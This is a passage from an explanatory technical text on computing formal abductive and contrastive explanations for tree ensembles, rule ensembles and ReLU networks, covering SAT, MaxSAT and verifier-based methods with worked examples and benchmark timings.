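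| Applicant | Tree for x₁ ∧ x₂ | Tree for x₁ ∧ x₃ | Constant tree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1,1) | approve | approve | approve | approved, 3 to 0 |
| (1,0,1,1) | reject | approve | approve | approved, 2 to 1 |
| (1,0,0,1) | reject | reject | approve | rejected, 2 to 1 |

Recognising a CXp of a forest is D^P-complete as well. Both results also hold for forests with weighted votes and for boosted trees, because any majority-vote forest can be converted into either with only a polynomial increase in size. These are worst-case results, however, and forests learned from real data are much easier to explain.

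### Encoding a majority vote

In 2021, Izza and Marques-Silva published a SAT encoding for majority-vote forests that represents the features, the trees and the vote. Izza and colleagues extended the approach to other ensembles in 2026.

A numerical feature can take infinitely many values, but the trees compare it with only a few thresholds. Suppose the trees that classify a flower compare its petal length with 2.45, 3, 4.75 and 4.85 centimetres. These thresholds divide the possible lengths into five intervals. Changing the length within one interval doesn't change the path in any tree, so the encoding only needs to record the interval.

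It uses four variables, where oₖ is true when the length is below the k-th split point. The clauses for o₁ → o₂, o₂ → o₃ and o₃ → o₄ ensure that a length below 2.45 is also below 3, and so on. The second interval, from 2.45 up to 3, is ¬o₁ ∧ o₂. Holding the petal length at 1.4 means setting o₁ to true, so an explanation that fixes this feature holds for every length below 2.45, not only for 1.4.

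Each leaf also has a variable, which is true exactly when all the conditions on the leaf's path hold. Further clauses state that exactly one leaf is true in each tree. Trees that contain the same path can share a variable. For a majority vote only the class at the leaf matters, so the encoding can use one variable for each tree and class instead. Let l(t,k) mean that tree t votes for class k. In a forest of n trees, class k gets more votes than the predicted class c exactly when

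Σₜ l(t,k) + Σₜ ¬l(t,c) ≥ n + 1.

The second sum counts the trees that do not vote for c, which is n minus the votes for c. If a tie between the two classes goes to k, the right-hand side can be n. With only two classes, the constraint simplifies to a minimum number of votes for the rival class, which in a forest of 100 trees is 51, or 50 if the rival wins ties.

With more classes, each rival of class c could have its own constraint. Izza and colleagues use only two, one for rivals that win ties against c and one for rivals that lose them, and add variables that select which rival to compare with c.

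SAT solvers do not add numbers, so the program has to turn the count into clauses. It can do this with a cardinality network, a circuit that sorts n true/false inputs so that the true ones come first. At least 51 inputs are true exactly when output 51 is true.

In the loan forest, a rejection needs two of the three votes. The constant tree always votes to approve, so both of the other trees must vote to reject. This gives ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ and ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃, the same two rejection clauses that describe the loan rule directly.

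### Running times for majority votes

Izza and colleagues tested the encoding on 31 public datasets with 2 to 11 classes. For each dataset, they trained a forest of 100 trees with a maximum depth between 3 and 6. The forests classified between 76 and 100 percent of the test data correctly. The experiments ran on a dual-core laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, with a five-minute limit for each explanation. The table shows averages per instance for some of the datasets.

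| Dataset | Features | Classes | Clauses | AXp length | AXp seconds | CXp length | CXp seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| karhunen (handwritten digits) | 64 | 10 | 70,224 | 35.2 | 2.78 | 10.6 | 0.87 |
| vowel | 13 | 11 | 88,696 | 8.1 | 1.15 | 2.1 | 0.87 |
| pendigits | 16 | 10 | 59,922 | 9.9 | 0.94 | 1.9 | 0.53 |
| texture | 40 | 11 | 64,187 | 23.2 | 0.93 | 3.0 | 0.66 |
| spambase | 57 | 2 | 28,284 | 18.2 | 0.11 | 3.8 | 0.21 |
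| sonar | 60 | 2 | 20,537 | 36.0 | 0.09 | 7.0 | 0.15 |
| iris | 4 | 3 | 25,603 | 2.0 | 0.03 | 1.3 | 0.13 |

Computing an AXp took more than one second on average for only two of the 31 datasets, karhunen and vowel. Computing a CXp took at most 0.87 seconds on average for every dataset. The AXp times come from the 2021 experiments and the CXp times are newer, so small differences between the two columns don't mean much.

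The number of classes seems to affect running time more than the number of features does. The sonar and karhunen forests have about the same number of features and AXps of about the same length, but computing an AXp takes around 30 times as long for karhunen, which has ten classes instead of two.

Tree depth is the main limit. Each additional level can double the number of leaves, so a tree of depth 6 has up to 64 leaves and one of depth 10 has up to 1,024. Izza and colleagues recommend their methods for ensembles of up to 100 trees per class, with a depth of at most 6. They expect the encoding to become unmanageable with any solver at a depth of about 8 to 10.

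The results also don't apply directly to forests from scikit-learn, a popular Python machine-learning library. Each leaf in these forests contains a probability for every class, and the forest averages these probabilities over all its trees instead of counting one vote per tree. The researchers had to modify the library to get majority-vote forests, and an explainer for the standard version has to handle weighted votes.

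### Boosted trees and MaxSAT

Boosted trees also use weighted votes. Each tree belongs to one class and adds a positive or negative score to that class's total, depending on the leaf the input reaches.

An SMT solver can represent the summed scores of boosted trees directly. The encoding gives each tree a real-valued variable for its score, adds up the scores for each class, and requires some other class's total to be at least as high as the predicted class's total. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva used this encoding in their 2019 work on boosted trees. But long sums of decimal numbers slow the solver down, and translating them into SAT clauses can produce very large formulas.

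In 2022, Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues, in *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, avoided the inequality by turning the comparison into an optimisation problem. For each rival class r, the solver looks for

max ( score of r − score of c )

over all inputs that agree with the instance on the held features. The hard clauses describe the intervals and leaves as before, and the soft clauses contain the scores. The held features are sufficient exactly when the maximum is negative for every rival. A maximum of zero or more comes with an input on which the rival at least draws level, and the test treats this input as a counterexample. With K classes, a test needs at most K − 1 of these optimisations.

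Izza and colleagues illustrate this with a small model for the iris dataset, which contains measurements of three species of flower. They trained it with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, using two trees per species. The table shows the combined score of each pair of trees for the relevant cases.

| Species | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| setosa | petal length < 2.45 | 0.72284 |
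| setosa | petal length ≥ 2.45 | −0.41527 |
| versicolor | sepal width < 2.95, petal width < 1.7, petal length < 4.85 | 0.64125 |
| versicolor | sepal width ≥ 2.95, petal length < 3 | −0.40355 |
| versicolor | sepal width ≥ 2.95, petal length ≥ 3 | −0.06659 |
| virginica | petal length < 4.75 | −0.41645 |
| virginica | petal length ≥ 4.75, petal width < 1.7 | 0.16249 |
| virginica | petal length ≥ 4.75, petal width ≥ 1.7 | 0.72452 |

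The flower to explain has sepal length 5.1, sepal width 3.5, petal length 1.4 and petal width 0.2. Setosa scores 0.72284, versicolor −0.40355 and virginica −0.41645, so the model predicts setosa.

If only the petal length is held at 1.4, setosa still scores 0.72284 and virginica −0.41645, because in this case those scores depend only on petal length. Versicolor's score can rise if the sepals are narrower, but only to 0.64125, which is still below setosa's. In the next case, the petal length is free and the other three features are held fixed.

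| Features held | Maximum for versicolor − setosa | Maximum for virginica − setosa | Setosa forced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| petal length | 0.64125 − 0.72284 = −0.08159 | −0.41645 − 0.72284 = −1.13929 | yes |
| all except petal length | −0.06659 + 0.41527 = 0.34868 | 0.16249 + 0.41527 = 0.57776 | no |

The first row shows that petal length is sufficient on its own. The second shows that no set without it is sufficient, since the classifier would label a flower with a petal length of 5 and otherwise identical measurements as virginica. The only AXp is therefore {petal length}.

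### Making the optimisation faster

The test only needs the sign of each maximum, so the solver can often stop before finding the exact value. The comparison of virginica with setosa shows how. Let R₁ be true if the petal length is below 2.45, and R₂ if it isn't. Let R₃, R₄ and R₅ stand for virginica's three cases, in the order of the table. The difference to maximise is

−0.41645 R₃ + 0.16249 R₄ + 0.72452 R₅ − 0.72284 R₁ + 0.41527 R₂.

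Soft clauses need positive weights, so the encoding replaces −0.72284 R₁ with 0.72284 ¬R₁ − 0.72284, and does the same for R₃. This leaves five soft clauses and a constant of −1.13929:

| Soft clause | R₅ | ¬R₁ | ¬R₃ | R₂ | R₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.72452 | 0.72284 | 0.41645 | 0.41527 | 0.16249 |

The soft clauses have a total weight of 2.44157, and clauses worth at least 1.13929 must be satisfied for virginica to match setosa's score. The violated clauses can therefore weigh at most 1.30228. Holding the petal length at 1.4 makes R₁ true and R₅ false, which already violates clauses worth 1.44736, so virginica can't win and the solver can ignore the other three clauses.

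The MaxSAT solver is core-guided. It first uses a SAT solver to check whether all the soft clauses can be satisfied together. If they can't, the SAT solver returns an unsatisfiable core. The MaxSAT solver then adds the unavoidable loss to a running total, relaxes the clauses in the core and repeats the check. The test against a rival class stops as soon as the total exceeds the largest loss with which that class could still win.

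Considering the heaviest clauses first helps the solver. Existing methods for grouping soft clauses by weight worked badly here because almost every leaf has a different score. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore start a new group when a weight is closer to the average of the smaller remaining weights than to the average of the current group. In the example, this produces three groups: R₅ and ¬R₁, then ¬R₃ and R₂, and finally R₄. The first group is enough to rule out virginica. Each completed group also yields an actual input. If the rival already wins on that input, the solver can stop and return it as a counterexample.

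Izza and colleagues keep one MaxSAT solver running for each rival, so that later tests can reuse earlier results. When they computed AXps of boosted trees with and without this reuse, reuse was faster on 98.6 percent of the instances, with an average speedup of 2.6 times.

The program can also run faster by first trying the rival most likely to win, because one winning rival is enough to show that a set is not sufficient. In searches for CXps, Izza and colleagues found that the counterexamples usually belonged to only two or three classes and that the same class tended to win many times in a row. Their program gives each class a score that rises when the class wins and gradually decays, and it tries the highest-scoring classes first. It also starts each search from the assignment found in the previous one.

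These two changes reduced the average time for a CXp from 24.36 to 3.54 seconds on one waveform dataset and from 12.71 to 4.40 seconds on karhunen. The waveform dataset has only three classes, so a better order can at most halve the number of calls. The rest of the speedup on that dataset must come from avoiding the slower calls or from the better starting points.

### MaxSAT compared with SMT

The experiments with boosted trees used 50 trees of depth 3 or 4 per class. Computing an AXp took 3.2 seconds on average with MaxSAT and 16.7 seconds with SMT. The slowest took 42 seconds with MaxSAT and almost 25 minutes with SMT. The difference was larger on harder datasets, and the SMT times varied widely between instances for the same classifier.

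The MaxSAT approach is fast even though its formula is much larger and it makes many more solver calls. Ignatiev and colleagues attribute its speed to the new variables that the solver introduces when it processes a core. These variables count how many clauses in the core are violated, which lets the solver learn facts about the long sum that it could not express in terms of single leaves.

The two methods are closer in speed for CXps. SMT was sometimes faster on two-class datasets, where a CXp often contains just one feature. MaxSAT was again better on large datasets with many classes, where SMT often ran out of time. The same was true of forests with weighted votes. Across the datasets, MaxSAT found a CXp in 1.30 seconds on average for boosted trees and 3.51 seconds for weighted forests. The SAT encoding took 0.31 seconds for majority-vote forests. The same constraints can be used with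 a different objective to find a smallest CXp.

Izza and colleagues also ran the program that computes anchors, and it took longer than the exact methods, even though anchors lack a full guarantee. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the same two methods for computing AXps of tree ensembles: SAT for majority votes and MaxSAT for boosted trees.

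### Majoritary reasons

Majoritary reasons avoid the hard sufficiency test for forests with two classes. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) defines a majoritary reason as a set of features that forces more than half of the trees, each taken separately, to vote for the predicted class. Removing any feature from the set breaks this property.

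Checking whether a set of fixed features forces one tree's vote only requires traversing that tree. The new test does this for every tree and counts the forced votes. Fixing more features never makes a forced vote uncertain, so the property is monotone and the deletion algorithm still works. The algorithm makes one pass through the forest for each feature, so it runs in polynomial time.

Every majoritary reason is a weak AXp, because a majority of certain votes decides the result. But it may contain features that an AXp doesn't need. Suppose that a bank's forest has three trees:

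1. The first approves applicants with a steady income and long custom.
2. The second approves applicants with a steady income but without long custom.
3. The third approves everyone.

An applicant with a steady income gets the vote of the third tree and of exactly one of the others, while an applicant without one gets only one vote. The forest therefore approves exactly the applicants with a steady income, and the AXp for (1,1,1,1) is {1}. But fixing feature 1 alone guarantees only the third tree's vote. The first tree's vote is guaranteed only if feature 4, long custom, is also fixed, so the majoritary reason is {1,4}. It is larger than the AXp because the test requires the same trees to form the majority for every input, although different trees can do so for different inputs.

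In their experiments, Audemard and colleagues found that majoritary reasons were generally shorter than AXps and faster to compute. They can be shorter even though every majoritary reason contains an AXp, because a search for an AXp returns only one of many, and that one may be long and have little in common with the majoritary reason. The smallest AXp is never longer than the smallest majoritary reason.

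Finding a smallest AXp of a forest was often too slow, so the researchers looked for smallest majoritary reasons instead. They used a MaxSAT solver that can be stopped at any time to return its best solution so far. These explanations were typically much shorter than the other kinds. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) also computes majoritary reasons for forests, along with contrastive explanations. It uses answer set programming, in which a solver finds the solutions to a set of logical rules.

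A majoritary reason is also a good seed for the deletion algorithm. In the example, starting from {1,4} would reduce the number of SAT calls needed to find the AXp {1} from four to two.

Audemard and colleagues later developed a similar shortcut for boosted trees. It finds the worst score that the free features allow in each tree and adds up these scores. If the predicted class still wins, the held features are sufficient. But the worst scores in different trees may require contradictory values. Suppose a class wins if its total is above zero. One tree gives it 2 points if x₁ = 1 and −1 if x₁ = 0, and a second tree does the opposite. The total is always 1, but adding the two worst cases gives −2, so the shortcut keeps feature 1 unnecessarily. In bad cases it may not remove any features.

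Izza and colleagues regard this shortcut as a preprocessing step for an exact method. They report that it typically saves a few seconds, and more on large two-class datasets with thousands of yes/no features. They left Audemard and colleagues' software, PyXAI, out of their comparison because some of its explanations had turned out to be wrong.

### Rule ensembles and rounded weights

Another way to make explanations faster is to train a model that is easier to explain. *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles* (Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2026) replaces the trees with weighted rules. Each rule has a few conditions and adds its weight to the score of one class if they all hold. A default rule gives every class a starting score. Unlike in a rule list, every rule that applies contributes to the scores.

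The number of rules is fixed before training and does not grow when a condition is added to a rule, whereas adding a level to a tree can double its number of leaves. Rules are also simpler to encode, because the encoding needs one variable for each distinct set of conditions and no clauses to ensure that exactly one leaf per tree is true.

Their small example for the iris data has these rules:

| Condition | Setosa | Versicolor | Virginica |
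|---|---|---|---|
| default | −0.31356 | −0.29661 | −0.38136 |
| petal length ≤ 2.45 | +0.38446 | −0.20587 | |
| petal length > 2.45 | −0.20329 | | |
| petal length > 5.05 and sepal width > 2.75 | | −0.20348 | |
| petal width > 1.75 | | | +0.65852 |

The last row combines two rules with the same condition. For the same flower as before, setosa scores 0.07090, versicolor −0.50248 and virginica −0.38136. Under the weights given by Hu and colleagues, the petal length of 1.4 isn't sufficient on its own, although they write that it again is. If the petal width is free, it can exceed 1.75, and virginica then wins with 0.27716. Petal width alone isn't sufficient either, because a longer petal lowers setosa to −0.51685, below versicolor. The AXp is therefore {petal length, petal width}. Counterexamples like these are easy to overlook even with seven rules, but a solver would find them.

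Hu and colleagues first adapted the MaxSAT method to rule ensembles. They then replaced the optimisation with a yes/no check of whether the rival class can score at least as high as the predicted class. The condition to check is a pseudo-Boolean constraint, which compares a weighted sum of true/false variables with a number. A program can translate it into SAT clauses only if the weights are integers, and large integers produce huge formulas.

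They therefore rounded all the weights to one or two decimal places and multiplied them by 10 or 100. With one decimal place, virginica draws level with or beats setosa in the example exactly when

7h₃ + 2h₄ − 4h₁ ≥ 1,

where h₁ means that the petal length is at most 2.45, h₄ that it is greater, and h₃ that the petal width is above 1.75. For the flower with only the petal length held, h₁ = 1 and h₄ = 0. The constraint holds if h₃ = 1, which gives the same counterexample as before.

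A comparison of rule ensembles with boosted trees covered 21 datasets, with explanations computed for up to 200 instances from each. The rule ensembles averaged 130 distinct rules, whereas the boosted trees had 401 distinct paths.

| Model | Test accuracy | Test | Average seconds per AXp | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.933 | MaxSAT | 0.72 | 13.58 |
| Rules | 0.931 | MaxSAT | 0.09 | 1.18 |
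| Rules, two decimals | 0.930 | SAT | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Rules, one decimal | 0.923 | SAT | 0.01 | 0.04 |

On these small datasets, the rules made explanations about eight times faster with hardly any loss of accuracy. The larger test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels and there are nine rival classes, so finding one AXp can take up to 7,056 solver calls. The researchers trained seven tree ensembles with about 10,000 to 15,000 distinct paths and six rule ensembles with about 15,000 to 20,000 rules. They explained 100 images for each model, with a two-hour limit per image. The times are averages over the images completed within the limit, and each range runs from the fastest to the slowest model.

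| Model | Test accuracy | Test | Average seconds per AXp | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.957–0.970 | MaxSAT | 2,853–5,183 | 87–100 |
| Boosted trees, two decimals | 0.957–0.970 | SAT | 2,278–4,593 | 2–68 |
| Boosted trees, one decimal | 0.957–0.969 | SAT | 39–354 | 99–100 |
| Rules | 0.950–0.958 | MaxSAT | 2,268–5,209 | 65–100 |
| Rules, two decimals | 0.950–0.959 | SAT | 568–1,601 | 91–100 |
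| Rules, one decimal | 0.903–0.935 | SAT | 13–33 | 100 |

Here, rounding made much more difference than switching from trees to rules. With MaxSAT, rules were hardly faster than trees. With one decimal place, the fastest tree ensemble took 39 seconds per image and classified 95.7 percent of the test images correctly, while the most accurate rule ensemble took 33 seconds and classified 93.5 percent correctly. Rules had a clear advantage only with two decimal places, where most searches on trees ran out of time.

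Rounding also changes the classifier. An AXp of the rounded model has a full guarantee for that model, but the original model may assign a different class to some inputs that the explanation covers. A bank that wants the guarantee to hold for its decisions has to make them with the rounded model.

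## Neural networks: exact tests and explanations within a distance

Trees and rules compare features with thresholds, and SAT clauses can express such comparisons directly. For a neural network, the deletion algorithm stays the same, but an exact sufficiency test has to account for the weighted sums that the network computes from its inputs.

### One ReLU as linear constraints

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a number a by taking a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and adding a constant. In the networks discussed here, most units then output max(0, a), a function called the ReLU ("rectified linear unit"). The last layer produces one number per class, and the network predicts the class with the largest number. Many networks also convert these numbers into probabilities, but the encoding can omit that step because it doesn't change which class has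 the largest number.

The following network has two ReLUs and decides on loans from an applicant's income x₁, savings x₂ and debt x₃, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1),  h₂ = max(0, x₃ − x₁).

The network approves the loan when the score h₁ − h₂ is above 0.15. The applicant v = (0.8, 0.7, 0.6) gets h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0, so it approves the loan.

Everything here is linear except the two maxima. To handle them, Ignatiev and colleagues used an encoding by Fischetti and Jo, which gives each ReLU two real variables y and s and one binary variable z:

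a = y − s,  y ≥ 0,  s ≥ 0,
z = 1 → y ≤ 0,
z = 0 → s ≤ 0.

If z = 1, then y = 0, so a = −s ≤ 0. If z = 0, then s = 0, so a = y ≥ 0. In both cases, y = max(0, a). For the applicant's second unit, a = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, which gives z = 1, y = 0 and s = 0.2.

Modern integer-programming solvers accept the two conditional constraints directly. The older alternative replaces them with y ≤ M(1 − z) and s ≤ Mz, where M is a number that neither y nor s can exceed. This alternative needs good bounds on a, because an M that is much too large slows the solver.

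In a sufficiency test, the requirement that the class differ becomes y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0.15. With more than two classes, the program checks each other class separately, as it does for boosted trees. Suppose the test fixes income and savings. Then y₁ = 0.5, so a rejection needs y₂ ≥ 0.35. Debt can't exceed 1, so y₂ is at most 0.2. The constraints therefore have no solution, and {1,2} is sufficient. An applicant with no income or no savings gets a score of 0 or less whatever their debt, so every sufficient set must include both features, and {1,2} is the only AXp.

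An SMT solver can run the same test. The formula can state that either a ≤ 0 and y = 0, or a ≥ 0 and y = a, without using z.

### Why undecided ReLUs make the test slow

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), Bassan, Elboher and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty of explaining networks to the complexity of the sufficiency test. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that searching a ReLU network for a counterexample is NP-complete, which makes the sufficiency test coNP-complete.

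The test is slow because of undecided ReLUs, for which a can be positive for some inputs that the test allows and negative for others. The solver may have to consider both cases for each of them. If a is at least 0 for every allowed input, the unit always outputs a, and if a is never above 0, the unit always outputs 0, so in either case the solver can replace the unit with a linear expression. Once the solver has chosen a case for every undecided ReLU, the whole network is linear, and a linear program can complete the test for that combination of cases. With 20 undecided ReLUs there are about a million combinations, and with 300 there are about 2 × 10^90.

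Solvers use branch and bound to avoid checking most of these combinations. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes the usual version. The verifier first computes a lower bound on the gap between the network's output for the predicted class and its largest output for any other class. If the bound is positive, no counterexample exists. Otherwise the verifier picks an undecided ReLU, splits the problem into the cases a ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0, and computes new bounds for each. It also searches for counterexamples during this process. In the worst case, the number of subproblems still grows exponentially.

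Freeing a feature widens the range of *a* in every unit that depends on it, so later removal tests tend to have more undecided ReLUs. Images are especially hard because an ordinary AXp lets every free pixel take any value from black to white.

### The experiments of 2019

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the encoding on networks with a single hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 ReLUs. They trained the networks on 12 public datasets with 9 to 32 features and allowed half an hour per dataset to explain all its samples. They then trained networks to distinguish between two handwritten digits, such as 1 and 3, in MNIST images. The table gives averages per explanation for some of the datasets.

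| Data | Features | AXp length | Seconds, integer programming | Seconds, SMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| backache | 32 | 19.3 | 0.85 | 5.08 |
| auto | 25 | 20.0 | 0.36 | 2.69 |
| hepatitis | 19 | 11.4 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| voting | 16 | 4.6 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| australian | 14 | 8.8 | 0.33 | 1.38 |
| cleve | 13 | 8.6 | 0.32 | 3.32 |
| MNIST, two digits | 784 | about 501 | 52.86 | none within an hour |

Integer programming had a lower average time than SMT on 10 of the 12 datasets, and its times varied less. For the cleve data, the slowest explanation took over a minute with SMT and 0.6 seconds with integer programming.

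Across the 12 datasets, an AXp contained 60.5 percent of the features on average. The smallest explanations contained 52.6 percent, but on three datasets the program could not find them for every sample in time. For MNIST it found none within an hour.

Explanations with 500 pixels are hard to read, and their shape depended heavily on the order of removal. Trying the pixels in order from the top left corner to the bottom right removed most of the upper part of the image and kept the lower part. Starting far from the centre kept pixels near the middle instead. Even then, the explanations for a 1 did not follow the shape of the digit. The strokes of a 1 often lie inside the area of a 3, so an explanation has to include some of the dark pixels that would be white in a 3.

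For one Republican in the House of Representatives data, the shortest explanation under the Bayesian classifier of Shih and colleagues had nine votes. Explanations for the same Republican under four neural networks had three to five. The researchers who tested the networks suggest that networks may generalise better. But the comparison is between different classifiers, so it can't show that one method of explaining is better than the other.

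These were the first experiments with ordinary AXps of neural networks, and Marques-Silva wrote in 2026 that there had been "no observable improvements since then". Binarized networks, for which computing an AXp took about half a second, seem to be a partial exception. For other networks, most later work changes the definition of an explanation.

### Explanations within a distance

A distance-restricted explanation considers only inputs close to the instance. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, define a set X as a weak AXp within distance ε if

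∀x ∈ D: ( [ xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ X ] ∧ ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε ) → κ(x) = c.

A set X of features is a weak AXp within distance ε if every input that agrees with v on X and lies within ε of v gets class c. A set of features is a weak CXp within distance ε if some input within ε of v differs from v only on those features and gets another class. As before, AXps and CXps are the subset-minimal weak ones.

The double bars denote a distance measure. Most experiments use ℓ∞, the largest change in any single feature, so ε = 0.05 allows each free pixel to become lighter or darker by up to 5 percent of the full range. The ℓ₀ distance is the number of features that change, so with ε = m it excludes nothing and the definition becomes the ordinary one. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses ℓ₀ to relate ordinary CXps to adversarial examples, which are altered inputs within a given distance that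 get another class. The size of the smallest ordinary CXp is the smallest number of features that an adversarial example has to change.

The distance has to suit the data. If the features are yes/no answers coded as 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ limit below 1 allows no change, so every set of features becomes sufficient. For such data, it makes more sense to measure distance by the number of changed features.

Both weak properties are still monotone, since fixing more features can only remove inputs from consideration, so all the algorithms for removing features still work. Huang and Marques-Silva also show that the AXps within ε are the minimal hitting sets of the CXps within ε, and vice versa.

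### The removal test as a robustness query

A robustness verifier takes a network, an input and a distance, and either proves that no adversarial example exists within that distance of the input or finds one. Many research groups build such verifiers, mainly to check networks for safety. The deletion algorithm can use one as its oracle. To test a feature, it fixes the other features still in the explanation at their values in v and lets the tested feature and those already removed vary within ε. If the verifier proves that no adversarial example exists under these constraints, the algorithm drops the feature.

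Huang and Marques-Silva list three requirements for the verifier:

1. It must allow the user to fix the values of individual features.
2. Every adversarial example it reports must be genuine.
3. If an adversarial example exists, it must find one.

The third requirement often fails in practice because the verifier runs out of time. The algorithm then keeps the feature, as if the verifier had found an adversarial example. The result is still a weak AXp within ε, but it may contain features that a longer search would have dropped.

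For m features, the algorithm needs m robustness queries. Marques-Silva concluded in 2024 that, apart from this factor, computing a distance-restricted explanation is about as hard as deciding robustness. Any improvement in verifiers therefore makes explanations faster to compute. The method also works for any classifier that has a suitable verifier, not only ReLU networks.

The first test used 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. Each has five inputs, five classes and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, 15 times as many ReLUs as the largest networks of 2019. Huang and Marques-Silva computed AXps at ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.1 with the verifier Marabou and allowed up to 80 minutes for each query. Each explanation took only five queries. The computation was slower at the larger ε because the verifier had more input points to rule out.

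### A larger distance, a different explanation

In the small loan network, ε determines whether an explanation needs the applicant's income. The table shows the removal test for income, with savings at 0.7 and debt at 0.6.

| ε | Income x₁ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | x₃ − x₁ | Lowest score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.4 to 0 | 0.3 | drop income |
| 0.3 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.2 to 0.7 | −0.4 to 0.1 | 0.1 | keep income |

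At ε = 0.2, the first unit is never negative and the second is never positive, so the score is x₁ − 0.3. It can't fall below 0.3, so the network always approves.

At ε = 0.3, the second unit is undecided and the verifier has to consider two cases. If the income is at least 0.6, the unit outputs 0 and the score is again at least 0.3. If the income is below 0.6, the unit outputs 0.6 − x₁ and the score becomes

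(x₁ − 0.3) − (0.6 − x₁) = 2x₁ − 0.9.

At x₁ = 0.5 the score is only 0.1. The applicant (0.5, 0.7, 0.6) is therefore an adversarial example, and income has to stay.

Repeating these tests for every set of features gives all the explanations at each of four distances. Every feature lies between 0 and 1, so a distance of ε = 1 imposes no restriction.

| ε | CXps | AXps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | ∅ |
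| 0.2 | {1,2}, {1,3} | {1}, {2,3} |
| 0.3 | {1}, {2,3} | {1,2}, {1,3} |
| 1 | {1}, {2} | {1,2} |

At ε = 0.1 no allowed change leads to a rejection, so the AXp is the empty set. As ε grows, new counterexamples appear and old ones remain. A set that is sufficient at one distance is therefore sufficient at every smaller distance, and the smallest AXp never gets smaller as ε increases. The number of AXps can rise or fall. Here it falls from two at ε = 0.3 to one at ε = 1, although Huang and Marques-Silva write that it never decreases.

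### VeriX

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applies the deletion algorithm to images, with Marabou as the verifier. It first measures how much setting each pixel to 0 or inverting it changes the network's confidence in the predicted class. It then tries to remove the pixels in order, starting with those that have the least effect.

The table compares this order with a random order and with anchors, on handwritten digits from MNIST and traffic signs from GTSRB, a German collection. Each sign image has 1,024 pixels. For VeriX, ε was 5 percent for the digits and 0.5 percent for the signs.

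| Method | Digits: pixels | Digits: seconds | Signs: pixels | Signs: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX, ordered by effect | 180.6 | 175 | 357.0 | 854 |
| VeriX, random order | 294.2 | 157 | 383.5 | 814 |
| Anchors | 494.9 | 13 | 557.7 | 26 |

Ordering the pixels made the explanations for digits 39 percent shorter but took 11 percent more time. It made little difference for the signs. The explanations often included background pixels. For example, the network also relies on certain pixels being dark to recognise a 2, because white ones there could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3.

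Wu and colleagues also pasted each anchor onto other images from the same dataset 1,000 times. The predicted class stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 digit anchors and 15 of 100 sign anchors. They give VeriX a score of 100 percent in the same comparison, but that figure refers to its guarantee within ε. The guarantee doesn't cover replacing the background, which changes many pixels by far more than 5 percent.

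Explanations took much longer to compute for larger and convolutional networks. At ε = 3 percent, explaining one digit took 161 seconds for a small fully connected network, 616 seconds for a larger one and 4,957 seconds for a convolutional network. For traffic signs, the convolutional network took about three and a half hours per image.

VeriX handled an MNIST network with 50,960 ReLUs in about half an hour per image by using a faster verifier that sometimes leaves a query undecided. Pixels whose queries are undecided stay in the explanation, which makes it larger. On the smaller digit network from the table, the faster verifier increased the average explanation from 181 to 331 pixels.

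VeriX can also explain a network that predicts a number, by requiring the prediction to stay within a chosen margin. Wu and colleagues tried this on a network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline using images from a wing camera. At ε = 5 percent, the explanations mostly followed the painted lines, but they also included an area at the bottom of the image where a centreline would sometimes appear.

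### VeriX+

VeriX+ produces shorter explanations than VeriX in less time. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that VeriX ranks pixels by deleting or inverting them, although the explanation only concerns changes up to ε. VeriX+ instead lets one pixel at a time vary within ε and computes a lower bound on the network's output for the predicted class. It then tries to remove pixels from the explanation, starting with those that have the highest bounds, since changing them lowers that output the least.

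Testing many pixels at once accounts for most of the time saved. VeriX+ also checks the rival classes in order, starting with the one in which the network is most confident, because that class is the most likely to provide a counterexample. On the convolutional network for traffic signs, this ordering alone reduced the time from 1,898 to 1,313 seconds.

The next table covers the first 100 test images for each network. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 1,024 pixels each. The averages leave out images whose class can't change within ε, because their explanations are empty.

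| Network | ε | VeriX: pixels | VeriX: seconds | VeriX+: pixels | VeriX+: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 5% | 186.7 | 92 | 179.5 | 28 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 5% | 105.7 | 439 | 100.8 | 42 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 1% | 529.4 | 615 | 333.6 | 150 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 1% | 569.0 | 1,898 | 355.8 | 251 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1% | 588.9 | 438 | 465.8 | 239 |
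| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1% | 664.8 | 1,617 | 553.5 | 371 |

The better order shortened the explanations by 37 percent for traffic signs but by only 4 or 5 percent for digits. Wu and colleagues suspect that the digit explanations were already close to the smallest possible.

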